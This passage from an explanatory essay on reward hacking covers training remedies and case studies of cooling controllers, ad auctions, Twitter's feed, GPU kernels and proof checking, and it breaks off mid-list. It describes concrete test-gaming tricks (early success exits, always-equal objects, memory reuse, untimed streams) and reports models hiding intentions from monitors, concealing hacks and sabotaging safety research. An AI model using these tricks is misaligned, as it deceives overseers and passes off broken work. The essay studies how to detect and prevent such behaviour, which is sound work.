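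Repeated training can turn a slight preference into a noticeable habit. Suppose one reply in 1,000 mentions a goblin, and each round of training multiplies the odds by 1.5. After ten rounds, about one reply in 18 would mention a goblin, although no single round made much difference.

OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026 and removed the faulty reward, but removing a reward doesn't retrain models that have already learned from it. OpenAI also added a line about the creatures to the standing instructions for GPT-5.5 in Codex.

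Noticing the problem was the hard part because, according to OpenAI, the habit did not show up as a failed test or a sudden change in a training measurement. It became measurable when a safety researcher asked to include the two words in an analysis of the chatbot's verbal habits. A bias towards confident wording might have done more harm and been harder to count. The owner of a narrow system can look for such biases by checking whether high-scoring and low-scoring outputs differ in features that shouldn't affect the score.

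Developers can also repair a learned grader by giving it better evidence. The Qwen Team first used language models to score web pages from their source code and screenshots, but the coding model learned to raise its score by writing increasingly long code. The team then had a program click through each page in a browser and asked the grader to score what happened. This kept code length stable and produced higher test scores. It also made grading more expensive, so the team had the program plan all its clicks in advance instead of choosing each one after seeing the last result. The grader can still miss faults in parts of the page that the plan leaves out.

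### Staying close to the starting model

Since no repair is certain to be complete, developers also limit how far training can move a model. The usual method is a KL penalty, under which training maximises

proxy − β × KL,

where KL is the divergence from the starting model and β sets the price of moving away. If training finds the best policy under this formula, each answer's new probability is proportional to

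old probability × e^(proxy/β).

Suppose 30 percent of the starting model's answers are honest leap-year functions that pass, 0.1 percent are hacks that pass, and the rest fail. A pass earns one point, and β is 0.1, so the formula multiplies the weight of every passing answer by about 22,000. Nearly every answer now passes, and about 0.3 percent are hacks, because the formula doesn't change the ratio of one hack to 300 honest functions.

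The penalty therefore preserves the starting model's preference among answers that the grader scores equally. This helps little on a job where the starting model's honest successes were as rare as its hacks, since half of the passing answers would then be hacks. It also helps little when the hack scores higher than an honest success. If the grader also rewards speed and the hack earns 1.5 points, hacks make up about a third of the answers even on the original job.

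*Correlated Proxies*, by Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan, proposes measuring the distance between two policies by comparing their occupancy measures, meaning the share of time each policy spends taking each action in each situation. The usual KL penalty instead compares the actions that the policies choose in each situation. A car that brakes slightly more often on a motorway ramp barely differs in its individual actions, but the extra braking can create a queue.

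They also replace KL with the chi-squared divergence,

χ² = Σ (new share − old share)² / old share,

which makes it very expensive for rare conduct to become common. If a behaviour takes up 0.1 percent of the starting policy's time and 10 percent of the new policy's, the KL divergence is about 0.37 and χ² is about 9.8. If the new policy does it half the time, KL rises to about 2.8 and χ² to about 249.

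This distance gives a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the starting policy, and measure each gain in standard deviations under that policy. Then

true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)] / r.

This follows from splitting the proxy into a part proportional to the true reward and a remainder uncorrelated with it. At a given distance, the remainder can add at most the square root to the proxy gain, so any proxy gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

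With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1.2 at a χ² of 2.25 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375. If further training raises the proxy gain to 1.5 but χ² to 9, the lower limit falls to −0.375, so the new policy could be worse than the old one.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method on the traffic, epidemic and insulin simulators that Pan and colleagues had used, and on a language model trained from human preferences. Penalising changes in occupancy led to better true reward in all four settings. Penalties on actions were sometimes difficult to set at a strength that prevented hacking and still allowed a useful improvement. Chi-squared penalties were less sensitive than KL penalties to the choice of strength, and often gave a higher true reward.

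The method takes more work because developers have to train a second network to estimate the difference in occupancy. They also need some measurements of the true reward to estimate r. The starting policy has to be acceptable already, since the penalty discourages good surprises, such as AlphaGo's Move 37, as well as bad ones. The method therefore suits a building that already has a working cooling controller much better than a job that no existing system can do.

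### When the agent finds the shortcut first

Developers can also stop training early, which Gao and colleagues found had the same effect on true reward as a KL penalty. This works if the model learns to do the job before it learns to hack. That happened in one of the Qwen Team's runs, where the share of honest passes fell sharply late in training while the overall pass rate stayed high. A developer would have needed an independent check to know when to stop, because the overall pass rate didn't reveal the hacking.

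The order can also be reversed. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, adapted a set of small grid-based games, built to study AI safety, into text that language models could play. In one game, an agent earns points for crossing arrows on a circular track, and the designers want it to complete laps. Çağatan and Zhao trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and models of every size learned to step back and forth across one arrow. The two largest earned about 22 of these proxy points but scored about zero on the hidden measure of progress, where steady laps would have scored about 50.

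In another game, a short route crosses a hazard that costs points only when a supervisor is present. The models learned to take the short route. Çağatan and Zhao tried several standard fixes:

| Fix | Result |
|---|---|
| Crediting individual steps instead of whole games | The model learned the same shortcut |
| Prompts that encourage exploration | The model explored at first, then settled on the shortcut |
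| Showing the model its last ten steps instead of two | No improvement |
| A small bonus for varied output | No improvement |
| A bonus ten times as large | Incoherent output and unstable training |

They explain that the models are competent enough to find the nearest reward immediately, so they never try the better route and training cannot reinforce it.

This is good evidence that more exploration of the usual kind may not help, but only weak evidence against Laidlaw and colleagues' method. Every run included a small KL penalty, and Çağatan and Zhao did not report trying a larger one or a chi-squared penalty. A stronger penalty might have stopped the models from stepping back and forth, but it could not have taught them to complete laps, because the untrained models did badly at the game too.

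The prompts also did not state the goal, so a person might have been equally unsure what the designers wanted. When Çağatan and Zhao told a much larger model to complete laps, its hidden score rose from about −9 to 22. A version of that model trained to reason at length scored 48 without that instruction. On this game, clearer instructions and better reasoning helped more than any change to training, although the comparison involves different models.

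### Penalising the hacks that a monitor finds

If the agent can still reach a shortcut, developers can discourage its use by lowering the reward for any attempt that a monitor flags. The Qwen Team's monitor examined the commands an agent ran, the sites it visited, the files it opened or edited, and its final code. It looked for known tricks, such as searching for the original fix. At regular intervals, a reviewing agent read a sample of new runs and added any recurring tricks to the monitor's list.

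The team trained one model with the monitor and one without, then tested both on three collections of software repairs. The average results were:

| Share of runs | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed with no hack flagged | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a hack flagged | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

Someone who saw only the last row would choose the wrong model. Without the monitor, about two in five passes were flagged as hacks.

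The same kind of monitor set the penalty and counted the hacks, so the 0.6 percent figure leaves out any hack that was not on its list. But a model that had only learned to evade the monitor would probably have kept its high overall pass rate. That rate fell by nearly 8 points, which suggests that the training removed real hacks. Held-out checks by people who had not designed the monitor would be better evidence.

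Even 0.6 percent exceeds the 0.2 percent limit for the company that reviews its agent's work. But the company's own rate could be lower, because its private bugs, unlike the ones in this test, usually have no published fixes to copy.

Other monitors read the model's written reasoning. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker and colleagues (2025) added such a monitor to the training reward. With limited optimisation, this produced agents that were more capable and better behaved, but training too hard against the monitor can teach a model to hide its intentions while it continues to hack.

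Developers can also use signals from inside the model. *From Rebound to Remedy* uses them to adjust the "advantage", the number that determines how strongly training reinforces an attempt. The best version, which multiplies the advantage by a correction, reduced the hacking rate from 79.0 to 18.1 percent in a 4-billion-parameter model and from 75.2 to 16.0 percent in an 8-billion-parameter one. Their scores on LeetCode programming problems rose from 11.5 to 20.1 and from 14.0 to 24.5, respectively. A version that added the correction instead left hacking rates of 44 to 48 percent. Even with the large improvement from the best version, a model that hacks in about one run in six still needs other safeguards on most jobs.

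### Prohibitions and ways out

A company that rents its model can't use any of these training methods, but it can change the prompt and give the agent an honest way to stop. When Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-5 impossible software repair tasks, letting it ask for human help reduced its hacking far more than the strictest prohibition did. Warnings that Prasad and colleagues added to their data tasks also had little effect.

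Asking for help takes up programmers' time, though, and impossible tasks can't be used to measure how often an agent would give up on a job it could have finished. If the company's agent asked for help in 5 percent of its 10,000 monthly sessions, and each request took a programmer ten minutes, answering them would take about 83 hours a month. That may be less time than repairing undetected hacks would take, but the company should measure both.

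Training can make an agent more honest about its failures. The Qwen Team trained a model on how software engineers had reacted to a coding assistant's work, reinforcing replies the engineers approved of and discouraging those they rejected. On tasks the new model still could not solve, a judge model scored its communication 26.5 percent higher than that of a model trained on the same records without distinguishing approved replies from rejected ones. The new model also made fewer pointless retries.

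Prohibitions are particularly weak when training still rewards the hack. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) trained four small models under several prompts. Two prompts that discouraged hacking delayed it and reduced it modestly, but almost all the submissions that passed were still hacks.

The prompts had a much larger effect on whether the models acknowledged their hacks in their reasoning. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B acknowledged 97.7 percent of its hacks under a neutral prompt, but none and 1.7 percent under the two discouraging prompts. Google's Gemma-3-12B still acknowledged nearly 90 percent, so this effect also depends on the model. A developer who adds a prohibition and then sees the model acknowledge fewer hacks should check the code before concluding that it has stopped hacking.

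Some developers do the reverse, using prompts that invite the model to hack during training and removing that invitation when the model is in use. In *Countdown-Code*, this method, called inoculation prompting, almost eliminated hacking in use for two models.

### Whether checking can keep up

All of these remedies depend on someone being able to recognise a hack. *The Verification Horizon* argues that this will get harder. Programmers have traditionally assumed that checking a solution is easier than finding one. The Qwen Team believes that coding agents are reversing this, because they can easily write complex programs that are hard to check against what the user meant. A grader is useful for training an agent until the agent becomes capable enough to hack it. Developers then improve the grader, and the cycle repeats.

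The team's own attempts show how hard it is to grade whole programs. It asked AI agents to choose the best of up to four versions of a program, then compared their choices with the results of the program's original tests. The most accurate agent, which used Claude Opus 4.7, matched the test results 70.4 percent of the time. Early versions of the grading agent often read the code without running it. Some repaired the program before grading it, or made excuses for failed tests. More detailed instructions helped for a while, but a final set of rules reduced one model's accuracy from 67.4 to 59.6 percent.

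*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) says that to avoid reward hacking, a grader must be correct, take far fewer resources than producing an answer, and stay correct when a system trains against it. The paper argues that such graders exist today only where formal rules determine whether an answer is correct, as in checking a mathematical proof, running a program or applying the rules of a game.

It also simulates a milder case, in which the grader is imprecise but nobody exploits its errors. Choosing the best of 4,096 answers with a grader whose scores correlate at 0.5 with the truth gave about half the improvement of a perfect grader. As with the random noise that Gao and colleagues considered, the errors wasted effort but did not make the result worse.

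Running a program shows exactly what it does, but only on the inputs that someone tries. The Qwen Team cites Rice's theorem, which says that no method can decide, for every possible program, any non-trivial question about what the program computes. The theorem does not rule out a complete check on a sufficiently narrow task, because it concerns all programs and unlimited inputs.

Suppose the leap-year function has to work only for the years 1583 to 9999. A grader can set a time limit, run the function where it can't interfere with the scoring, and compare all 8,417 answers with a trusted calendar. A list of memorised answers that passed would be ugly but correct. Even a more capable agent could not pass with an incorrect function, because the grader checks every year.

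Very few tasks are that small. A function that counts the days between two dates in the same range has more than nine trillion possible pairs of inputs. The owner can still draw 3,000 pairs at random after the agent has finished and compare the function's answers with a trusted calendar. If all 3,000 answers are right, the error rate on such pairs is below 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence, by the rule of three. This limit holds however clever the agent is, because the agent can't know which pairs the owner will draw. The owner has to draw new pairs for every submission. A sample this small would also probably miss an error that affects one pair in a million.

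This protection requires an exact standard to compare against. An agent that repairs software has one for some of its work, such as the output of a calculation, but not for whether the next programmer will understand the code. A feed has no exact standard for whether the reader benefited. A physical system may also lack one, but its operators can enforce limits on temperature or pressure.

Even when a narrow task has no exact standard, a company that is satisfied with its present agent can keep that version while it improves the checks. The Qwen Team's argument depends on the agent getting stronger, which does not happen while the version stays the same. The company has to repeat the audit before it accepts the supplier's next model.

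## Five narrow systems in use and how their gaps were handled

Better graders and training methods help little unless someone notices a gap, measures it and accepts a lower score to close it. Five narrow systems have enough public evidence to trace that process from the first signs of a gap to what remained after the repairs.

| System | Intended goal | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling | Safe servers and comfortable rooms for less energy | Measured energy use, within set limits |
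| Search advertising | Lasting income from adverts that users find useful | Income during a short experiment |
| Twitter's feed | Posts that readers value | Predicted replies, shares and viewing time |
| GPU code | Faster programs that give the same answers | Running time, after a correctness test |
| Machine-checked mathematics | A proof of the theorem the mathematician had in mind | A program's acceptance of a formal proof |

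### Cooling data centres and buildings

In 2016, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind trained neural networks to recommend settings for the pumps, chillers and cooling towers in Google's data centres. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) explains that the networks predicted power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total energy a building uses divided by the energy its computers use. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to rule out settings that would break the operating limits.

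PUE is a flawed proxy because wasting energy inside the computers improves it. Suppose the computers use 10 megawatts and everything else uses 2, for a PUE of 1.2. If less cooling saves 0.3 megawatts but makes the servers' own fans use another 0.5, total use rises from 12 to 12.2 megawatts, yet PUE improves to 1.16. A limit on temperature leaves little room for this, but without such limits the score would reward the waste.

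Google tested the recommendations by turning them on and off in a working data centre. PUE fell when they were on and rose again when they were off. Evans and Gao report a 40 percent cut in cooling energy, which is the company's own figure.

Data-centre staff found it too much work to carry out the recommendations by hand, so by 2018 the system controlled the cooling directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes eight safeguards. For example, the system discards actions it rates as low-confidence, and the local controller checks every instruction against its own limits before carrying it out. Staff can take over at any time, and the old control rules then resume. Google also kept the system within a narrower range than the equipment allowed, knowing this would reduce the savings.

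The savings rose from 12 to about 30 percent over nine months. This is weaker evidence than the on-off test because the savings were measured against the data centres' past performance, and other things may have changed since then.

The best evidence comes from two sites outside Google, a university campus and a building with shops, flats and a clinic. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) rewarded their controller only for using less energy. Switching the cooling off would have earned the highest reward. They specified the rest of the goal through 59 limits on the controller's actions and 24 on the resulting measurements, such as water temperature.

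Every five minutes, the controller considered up to 100,000 permitted combinations of 12 settings. Ten networks predicted the energy use and the limited measurements for each. The controller kept a combination only if, for each upper limit,

average prediction + standard deviation of the predictions ≤ limit.

With a limit of 45°F, a predicted 44.5°F would be acceptable if the standard deviation were 0.3°F but not if it were 0.8°F. The controller usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for uncertainty. In 5 percent of its decisions, it tried promising combinations with less certain predictions to learn more.

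One gap appeared before the controller was ready for use. The old control rules had rarely varied some settings, so the networks could predict energy use accurately from the weather and the building's demand without using those settings. Low prediction error was therefore a poor proxy for how well a network could guide the choice of settings. Luo and colleagues added tests of cause and effect, such as whether the predicted energy use changed correctly when the number of chillers went from two to one. They chose models by these tests, even when that meant a higher prediction error.

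Other gaps came from the limits, because the building managers had never had to write down everything they wanted in mathematical form. Sometimes the limits conflicted and left the controller with no permitted action, in which case control returned to the old rules. Some limits were so tight that the old rules broke them too. These faults mostly made the controller too cautious. The researchers found them by comparing the controller's decisions with the old rules' decisions, and corrected them with Trane, the company that supplied the building-management system.

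One of the controller's discoveries is harder to judge. The limit of 45°F applied to a thermometer on the main supply pipe, while the thermometers inside the chillers read 2°F higher. The controller learned to set the chillers to 47°F, which made the main thermometer read 45°F. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, which is correct if the main thermometer was accurate. If it was reading 2°F too low, the controller would have sent out warmer water than the managers wanted while the recorded temperature stayed within the limit.

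To measure the savings, the researchers alternated daily between the controller and the old rules for three months at each site. They excluded the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar weather and demand. The controller used 9 percent less energy at one site and 13 percent less at the other, and it stayed within the limits about as often as the old rules did. Trane had tuned the old rules before the test, which made them a stronger baseline than most buildings would provide.

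The trials took place in milder seasons, and the savings were smaller on hot days with high demand. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that these were two field experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout. It also does not count Google's data-centre system as reinforcement learning without a public primary source. Whether that system counts is partly a question of labels, since Luo and colleagues describe their algorithm as similar to the one in the data centres. Under either label, the system searches for settings that score well, so it can exploit a flawed scoring rule.

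### Search adverts and the users who stopped looking

Internet companies usually decide whether to adopt a change by showing it to a random group of users and comparing them with everyone else for a week or two. If extra adverts bring in more money during the test, the company adopts them. People therefore do much of the optimising, but the score can mislead them as it would a machine.

The gap in this case was that users who see poor adverts learn to ignore adverts in general. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe how Google's search-advertising team measured this. The effect is small and slow, and changes of season or in the rest of the system can easily hide it. The team isolated it by comparing groups of browsers with different histories:

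| Group | Adverts until yesterday | Adverts today |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone else | Usual number | Usual number |
| Long-exposure group | More | More |
| One-day group, chosen afresh each day | Usual number | More |

The last two groups see the same adverts today, so if the long-exposure group clicks less, its earlier exposure must be the reason. When the experiment ends, the team can check the result by returning the long-exposure group to the usual adverts. If those users still behave differently from everyone else, the remaining difference is learned.

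In ten such experiments, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level along roughly exponential curves. Suppose extra adverts raise income by 5 percent at first, but users gradually become 8 percent less willing to click. If the learning has a time constant of three months, income after t months, relative to the old level, is

1.05 × [1 − 0.08 × (1 − e^(−t/3))].

| Time since the change | Start | 2 weeks | 3 months | 12 months |
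|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on income | +5.0% | +3.7% | −0.3% | −3.2% |

With these invented figures, a two-week test would recommend a change that loses money within three months.

*Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), the conference paper behind their summary, traces the learning to the quality of the adverts that users had seen or clicked, including the pages the adverts led to. The researchers built a model that predicts the long-term effect from measurements taken in a short test, and Google used it to set a new objective. In 2011 Google had already changed the auction that decides which adverts appear, giving more weight to whether users were satisfied after clicking. It also cut the number of adverts on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say benefited both users and the business.

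The new objective is still a proxy. The team measured users' willingness to click, which can stay high even if the adverts do users little good. It fitted its model to a small number of studies, each lasting about three months, and found the effects of changes to the page's design much harder to predict than those of changes to the adverts. Experiments on users also can't show how advertisers will respond. The researchers considered whether the effect might come from some peculiarity of the browsers they could follow for months, but argued that such a peculiarity would be unlikely to track the quality of the adverts so closely. The argument is good, although it comes from the company that sells the adverts.

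### A feed that readers only slightly preferred

Twitter (now X) ranked its main feed by predicting what each user would do with a tweet. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that the ranking used ten such predictions in April 2023, including whether the user would reply, share the tweet or linger on it for at least two minutes. The ranking succeeded by Twitter's own measure, since the company's experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with it than with a feed that showed the newest tweets first.

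In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 people, whose browsers recorded the first ten tweets in their ranked feeds. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then rated the tweets in random order, including on whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. Comparing the two sets separates the effect of the ranking from the effect of the user's choice of accounts, because the newest tweets come only from accounts the user follows.

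| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with newest first, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the tweet's author | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of their own political out-group | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

The last two rows measure the goal most directly. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random tweet from the ranked feed would be rated higher than a random tweet from the newest-first feed about 52 percent of the time. For political tweets, the figure would be only about 45 percent. Overall, the ranking chose tweets that readers said they wanted very slightly more, but it made the feed much angrier and chose political tweets that they wanted less.

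The researchers could not change Twitter's ranking, but they simulated another one by keeping the ten tweets each person had rated highest out of 20 or so. The selected tweets were less angry and less partisan. But nearly all the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Readers' stated preferences are therefore also a proxy with a gap, at least for anyone who wants people to see opposing views. When the researchers broke ties between equally rated tweets by choosing the less hostile one, hostility fell a good deal and readers did not see more tweets from their own side.

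The ranking was still based on engagement two months after the audit. Milli and colleagues explain that engagement remains the industry's main signal because platforms rarely learn what users say they want. The company also had less reason than Google to look for a gap, because the measure it cared about had gone up.

How much harm the ranking did is uncertain. The audit recorded feelings immediately after reading single tweets, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users overall. Experiments on Facebook and Instagram, which Milli and colleagues cite, found no significant effect of ranking on hostility between political camps over up to three months. But neither kind of study measures what happens if users learn to write angrier posts because those rank higher.

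### GPU code that was too fast to be true

A kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor (GPU), and few people can write fast ones. In February 2025 the start-up Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, named after Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs. The system used language models to turn ordinary machine-learning code into kernels, then repeatedly modified the fastest ones. Sakana claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times.

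Other people tried the kernels within days. One found that a kernel made the work three times slower, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model*. Import AI (2025), a newsletter, reports that an outside user found that some of the kernels had bypassed the correctness check. In a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), Sakana admitted that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code".

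A fault in KernelBench, a widely used set of 250 kernel-writing tasks, shows how such an exploit can work. *Kevin* (2025) explains that KernelBench ran a trusted program immediately before the new kernel. The new kernel could receive the same memory for its output, with the trusted program's answer still in it. A kernel that computed only part of the answer would then appear to have computed all of it. The remedy was to run the new kernel first, before the right answer was anywhere in memory.

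A timer can also miss some of the work it is meant to measure. A GPU can work on several queues of instructions, called streams, at once. In *CUDA-L1* (2025), a system trained by reinforcement learning wrote code that moved work to extra streams the timer didn't measure. The code appeared to run 18 times faster, although the computation took as long as before.

Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1* added a check that doesn't depend on finding the trick. No kernel can finish faster than the hardware allows, so

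shortest possible time = the larger of (operations ÷ peak operations per second) and (bytes moved ÷ peak bytes per second).

Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations. Nvidia's H100 processor can do at most about 990 trillion a second at the precision used, so the job must take at least 0.14 milliseconds. Moving the data takes at least 0.03 milliseconds, so the arithmetic sets the limit. If a kernel's measured time for the full calculation is shorter than 0.14 milliseconds, the kernel must be cheating or the measurement must be wrong. But if an honest kernel took 1.4 milliseconds, a fake could still show a speed-up of nearly ten times without breaking the limit. Stanford Scaling Intelligence advises people to inspect any high-scoring kernel by hand, because new exploits keep appearing after it patches the known ones.

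In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), Sakana's researchers later measured how much such faults can inflate a result. They ran a new version of their system on 200 KernelBench tasks. The average speed-up was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 when they left out the tasks with exploitable faults. A few fake speed-ups can raise an average this much. If 97 of 100 kernels were 1.5 times faster and three appeared to be 100 times faster, the average would be about 4.5, while the median would stay at 1.5.

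Lange and colleagues' replacement benchmark varies the inputs and starting conditions and times each kernel in several ways. On its tasks, the system's best kernels were up to 2.5 times faster than the standard code, which is far below the original claims but still useful. They also use language models to reject bad kernels before testing them on a GPU. These models were correct about 73 to 82 percent of the time, which is good enough to save testing time but not to replace the tests.

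*Kernel Contracts* (2026) attributes the cheating kernels to a missing requirement, since the benchmark never tested them on inputs of a different shape (arrays with different dimensions). Held-out shapes would catch a kernel that had memorised its answers, but not one that reuses the trusted program's memory, because the right answer for the new shape would be there too. The owner needs to add tests with held-out shapes and also stop kernels from reusing that memory.

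By March 2026 the attempts had not stopped, but graders were catching more of them. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) rejected 589 kernels, or 14.5 percent of all those that agents submitted. These were the most common reasons:

| What the kernel did | Share of submissions |
|---|---|
| Calculated at lower precision, then converted the result back | 6.4% |
| Replaced the function that measures time | 3.3% |
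| Hid work on a stream that the timer did not record | 2.5% |
| Saved the right answer during the correctness test and replayed it during timing | 1.6% |

An owner who doesn't need the full precision might welcome the kernels in the first row. Without them, the rejected share would be about 8 percent. That is still high for a precisely specified task, and it doesn't count any hacks that the checks missed.

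### Mathematics with a machine to check it

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. If it accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from the stated assumptions unless the checker has a bug, so there is almost no gap between an accepted proof and a correct one. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) treats a reliable checker's approval as strong grounds for belief.

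The gap is now in the formal statement of the theorem. Someone has to translate the theorem a mathematician has in mind into the formal language, and the checker can't verify that the translation is right.

Goldbach's conjecture shows how easily this can go wrong. It says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and nobody has proved it. A correct translation says that for every even n above 2 there are numbers p and q such that

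p is prime, and q is prime, and p + q = n.

Suppose the translator instead writes that there are numbers p and q such that

if p is prime and q is prime, then p + q = n.

The second version looks similar but is trivial to prove by choosing 4 for both p and q. Since 4 isn't prime, the "if" part is false, and logicians count an "if" statement with a false condition as true. A proof assistant would accept this proof for every n, but it would bring the conjecture no closer to a solution.

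One way to catch such a mistake is to test the statement on a case where it should fail. The number 11 is not the sum of two primes, so the formula for n = 11 should be unprovable, but the same trick proves the faulty version. This check serves the same purpose as a held-out test, but it only helps if someone knows a case that should fail. A mathematician who didn't write the translation should still read it.

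Faulty statements matter most when the others are hard, just as hacks make up a larger share of passing code on hard jobs. Suppose 20 statements in a collection of 1,000 are accidentally trivial and the rest are open problems. If an AI system proves all 20 and only five of the others, 80 percent of its accepted proofs are worthless, even though the checker made no mistakes. An owner who expects a surprising result should check the statement most carefully when the system succeeds.

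Weaker checking leaves more room for hacks. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses language models to write and improve programs, which are then evaluated by a scoring program that users have to write. It suits problems that involve constructing something, such as an efficient arrangement of circles. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve exploited faults in the set-up instead of finding real solutions. One fault was checking a condition that must hold everywhere, such as positivity, only at separate points. Another was relying on judgements from cheap, unreliable language models.

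Checking a function only at separate points can miss places where it fails. Suppose a function has to be positive everywhere between 0 and 1, and the scorer tests it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function cos(20πx) passes the test because it equals 1 at every one of those points, but it falls to −1 halfway between them. Testing more points would expose this function, but a search could then find one that oscillates faster.

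A better scorer also uses a bound on how steep the function can be. If the slope never exceeds L in absolute value and the points are a distance h apart, the function can fall by at most L × h/2 between a point and the nearest midpoint. A value above L × h/2 at every point then guarantees that the function is positive everywhere. For cos(20πx), L is about 63 and h is 0.1, so the scorer requires a value above about 3.1 at each point and rejects the function, which never exceeds 1. This closes the loophole completely, as long as someone has proved the bound on the slope.

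According to *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), mathematicians who use AlphaEvolve still have to design scores that reflect the intended mathematics, treat the results as conjectures or proof sketches, and supply the arguments that turn them into theorems. A construction that passes a finite set of tests may suggest a general pattern but doesn't prove it.

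### What went with success

These five cases can make some explanations more plausible than others, but they can't show how often owners of narrow systems manage their gaps. They were chosen because they were well documented, companies are more likely to publish their successes, and some failures leave no trace. Even if the five were a random sample and three of them counted as successes, the true share of successes could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent.

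| System | Time needed to see the gap | Independent measure of the goal | Owner's reason to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling | Minutes for temperature, months for savings | Days under the old rules | It pays for energy and damage |
| Search advertising | Months | Long experiments | Ignored adverts cost it money |
| Twitter's feed | Two weeks for the audit | A survey of readers | Weak, since engagement had risen |
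| GPU code | Days, once outsiders ran the kernels | Independent runs and hardware limits | Strong after the public failure |
| Machine-checked mathematics | Seconds for a proof, longer for its meaning | A mathematician who reads the statement | A proof of the wrong theorem is useless |

Fast feedback seems to have mattered less than one might expect, because it helps only if it measures the goal. Google's advertising team waited months for each result and still corrected its objective. Sakana's system got a score for every kernel almost immediately, but the score was wrong. In the cooling trials, quick feedback measured the goal fairly well, because a thermometer shows within minutes whether the water is too warm.

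All five owners could undo their decisions, so reversibility can't explain the differences. A building can return to its old control rules, for example, and a mathematician can withdraw a claim. But reversibility made it much less risky to learn by experiment. Luo and colleagues could change controllers every day because a bad day did little harm, and Google could risk showing some users too many adverts for three months.

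Nobody found a gap without an independent measure, but having one wasn't enough to get the gap closed. Search advertising and Twitter's feed are the most useful systems to compare, because both compete for people's attention and both had a gap that short experiments could not show. Google found through long experiments that its gap was costing it money, and it reduced the number of adverts. Milli and colleagues used a survey to find a gap in Twitter's feed that mostly harmed readers. The two companies differed in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that market forces did too little about social media.

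The cooling controller and the kernel writer also differed in what they could do and how their output was checked, which the table doesn't show. Both were under strong pressure to improve a numerical score. The controller could choose only 12 settings, and a separate system checked each choice before the equipment moved. The kernel writer could produce any program, and that program ran alongside the code that evaluated it.

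## Whether hacking learned on one task stays on that task

A cooling controller that learns to exploit a badly placed thermometer can do little else with what it has learned. A general language model uses the same parameters to write code, summarise contracts, answer customers and run commands on a computer, so training that teaches it to cheat on a coding test can also change its behaviour on the other jobs. The model might misbehave on unrelated work, or it might stay on the narrow job and use more harmful means to get its score.

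### From faked tests to sabotage

Earlier work at Anthropic examined, in a controlled setting, how specification gaming could develop into more concerning behaviour. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), also at Anthropic, used a more realistic setting in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They trained models by reinforcement learning on coding environments from Anthropic's real training, where a program could pass the tests without solving the problem.

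*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* borrows the set-up and describes three of the hacks. A program could end the test run early with a success signal, return an object that equals anything it is compared with, or add a settings file that causes failed tests to be reported as passes.

The researchers told the model about these tricks instead of waiting for it to discover them. They either described the tricks in the prompt or first trained the model on synthetic documents about them, to imitate what a model might pick up from ordinary technical writing. Reinforcement learning then made the hacks common because they scored well.

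After the model learned to hack, it also began to misbehave in ways that training had never rewarded. Rogero lists deception, disrupting monitors and sabotaging safety research. The model attempted sabotage in 12 percent of cases.

Reading the documents can't fully explain the other misbehaviour, because it rose when the hacking began, after the model had already read them. Reading them may still have contributed, since Hu, Wright and colleagues found in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* that reading about hacking can itself change how often a model hacks.

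Anthropic then gave the model ordinary safety training, in which people's preferences between chat replies shape the reward. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that this eliminated misbehaviour on tests that resembled chat, but that up to 70 percent of it remained on some tests where the model worked as an agent. For example, if hacking had raised the rate of some misconduct from 0 to 10 percent in both settings, the model could show none on the chat test after safety training and still misbehave in 7 percent of its runs as an agent. A company that wants to use a model as a coding agent should give little weight to a chat test that finds no misbehaviour.

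### Giving permission during training

The remedy that worked best in this study was inoculation prompting, which leaves the faulty grader in place and changes what the model is told about the hack:

1. Developers add a line to the training prompt saying that reward hacking is acceptable on this task.
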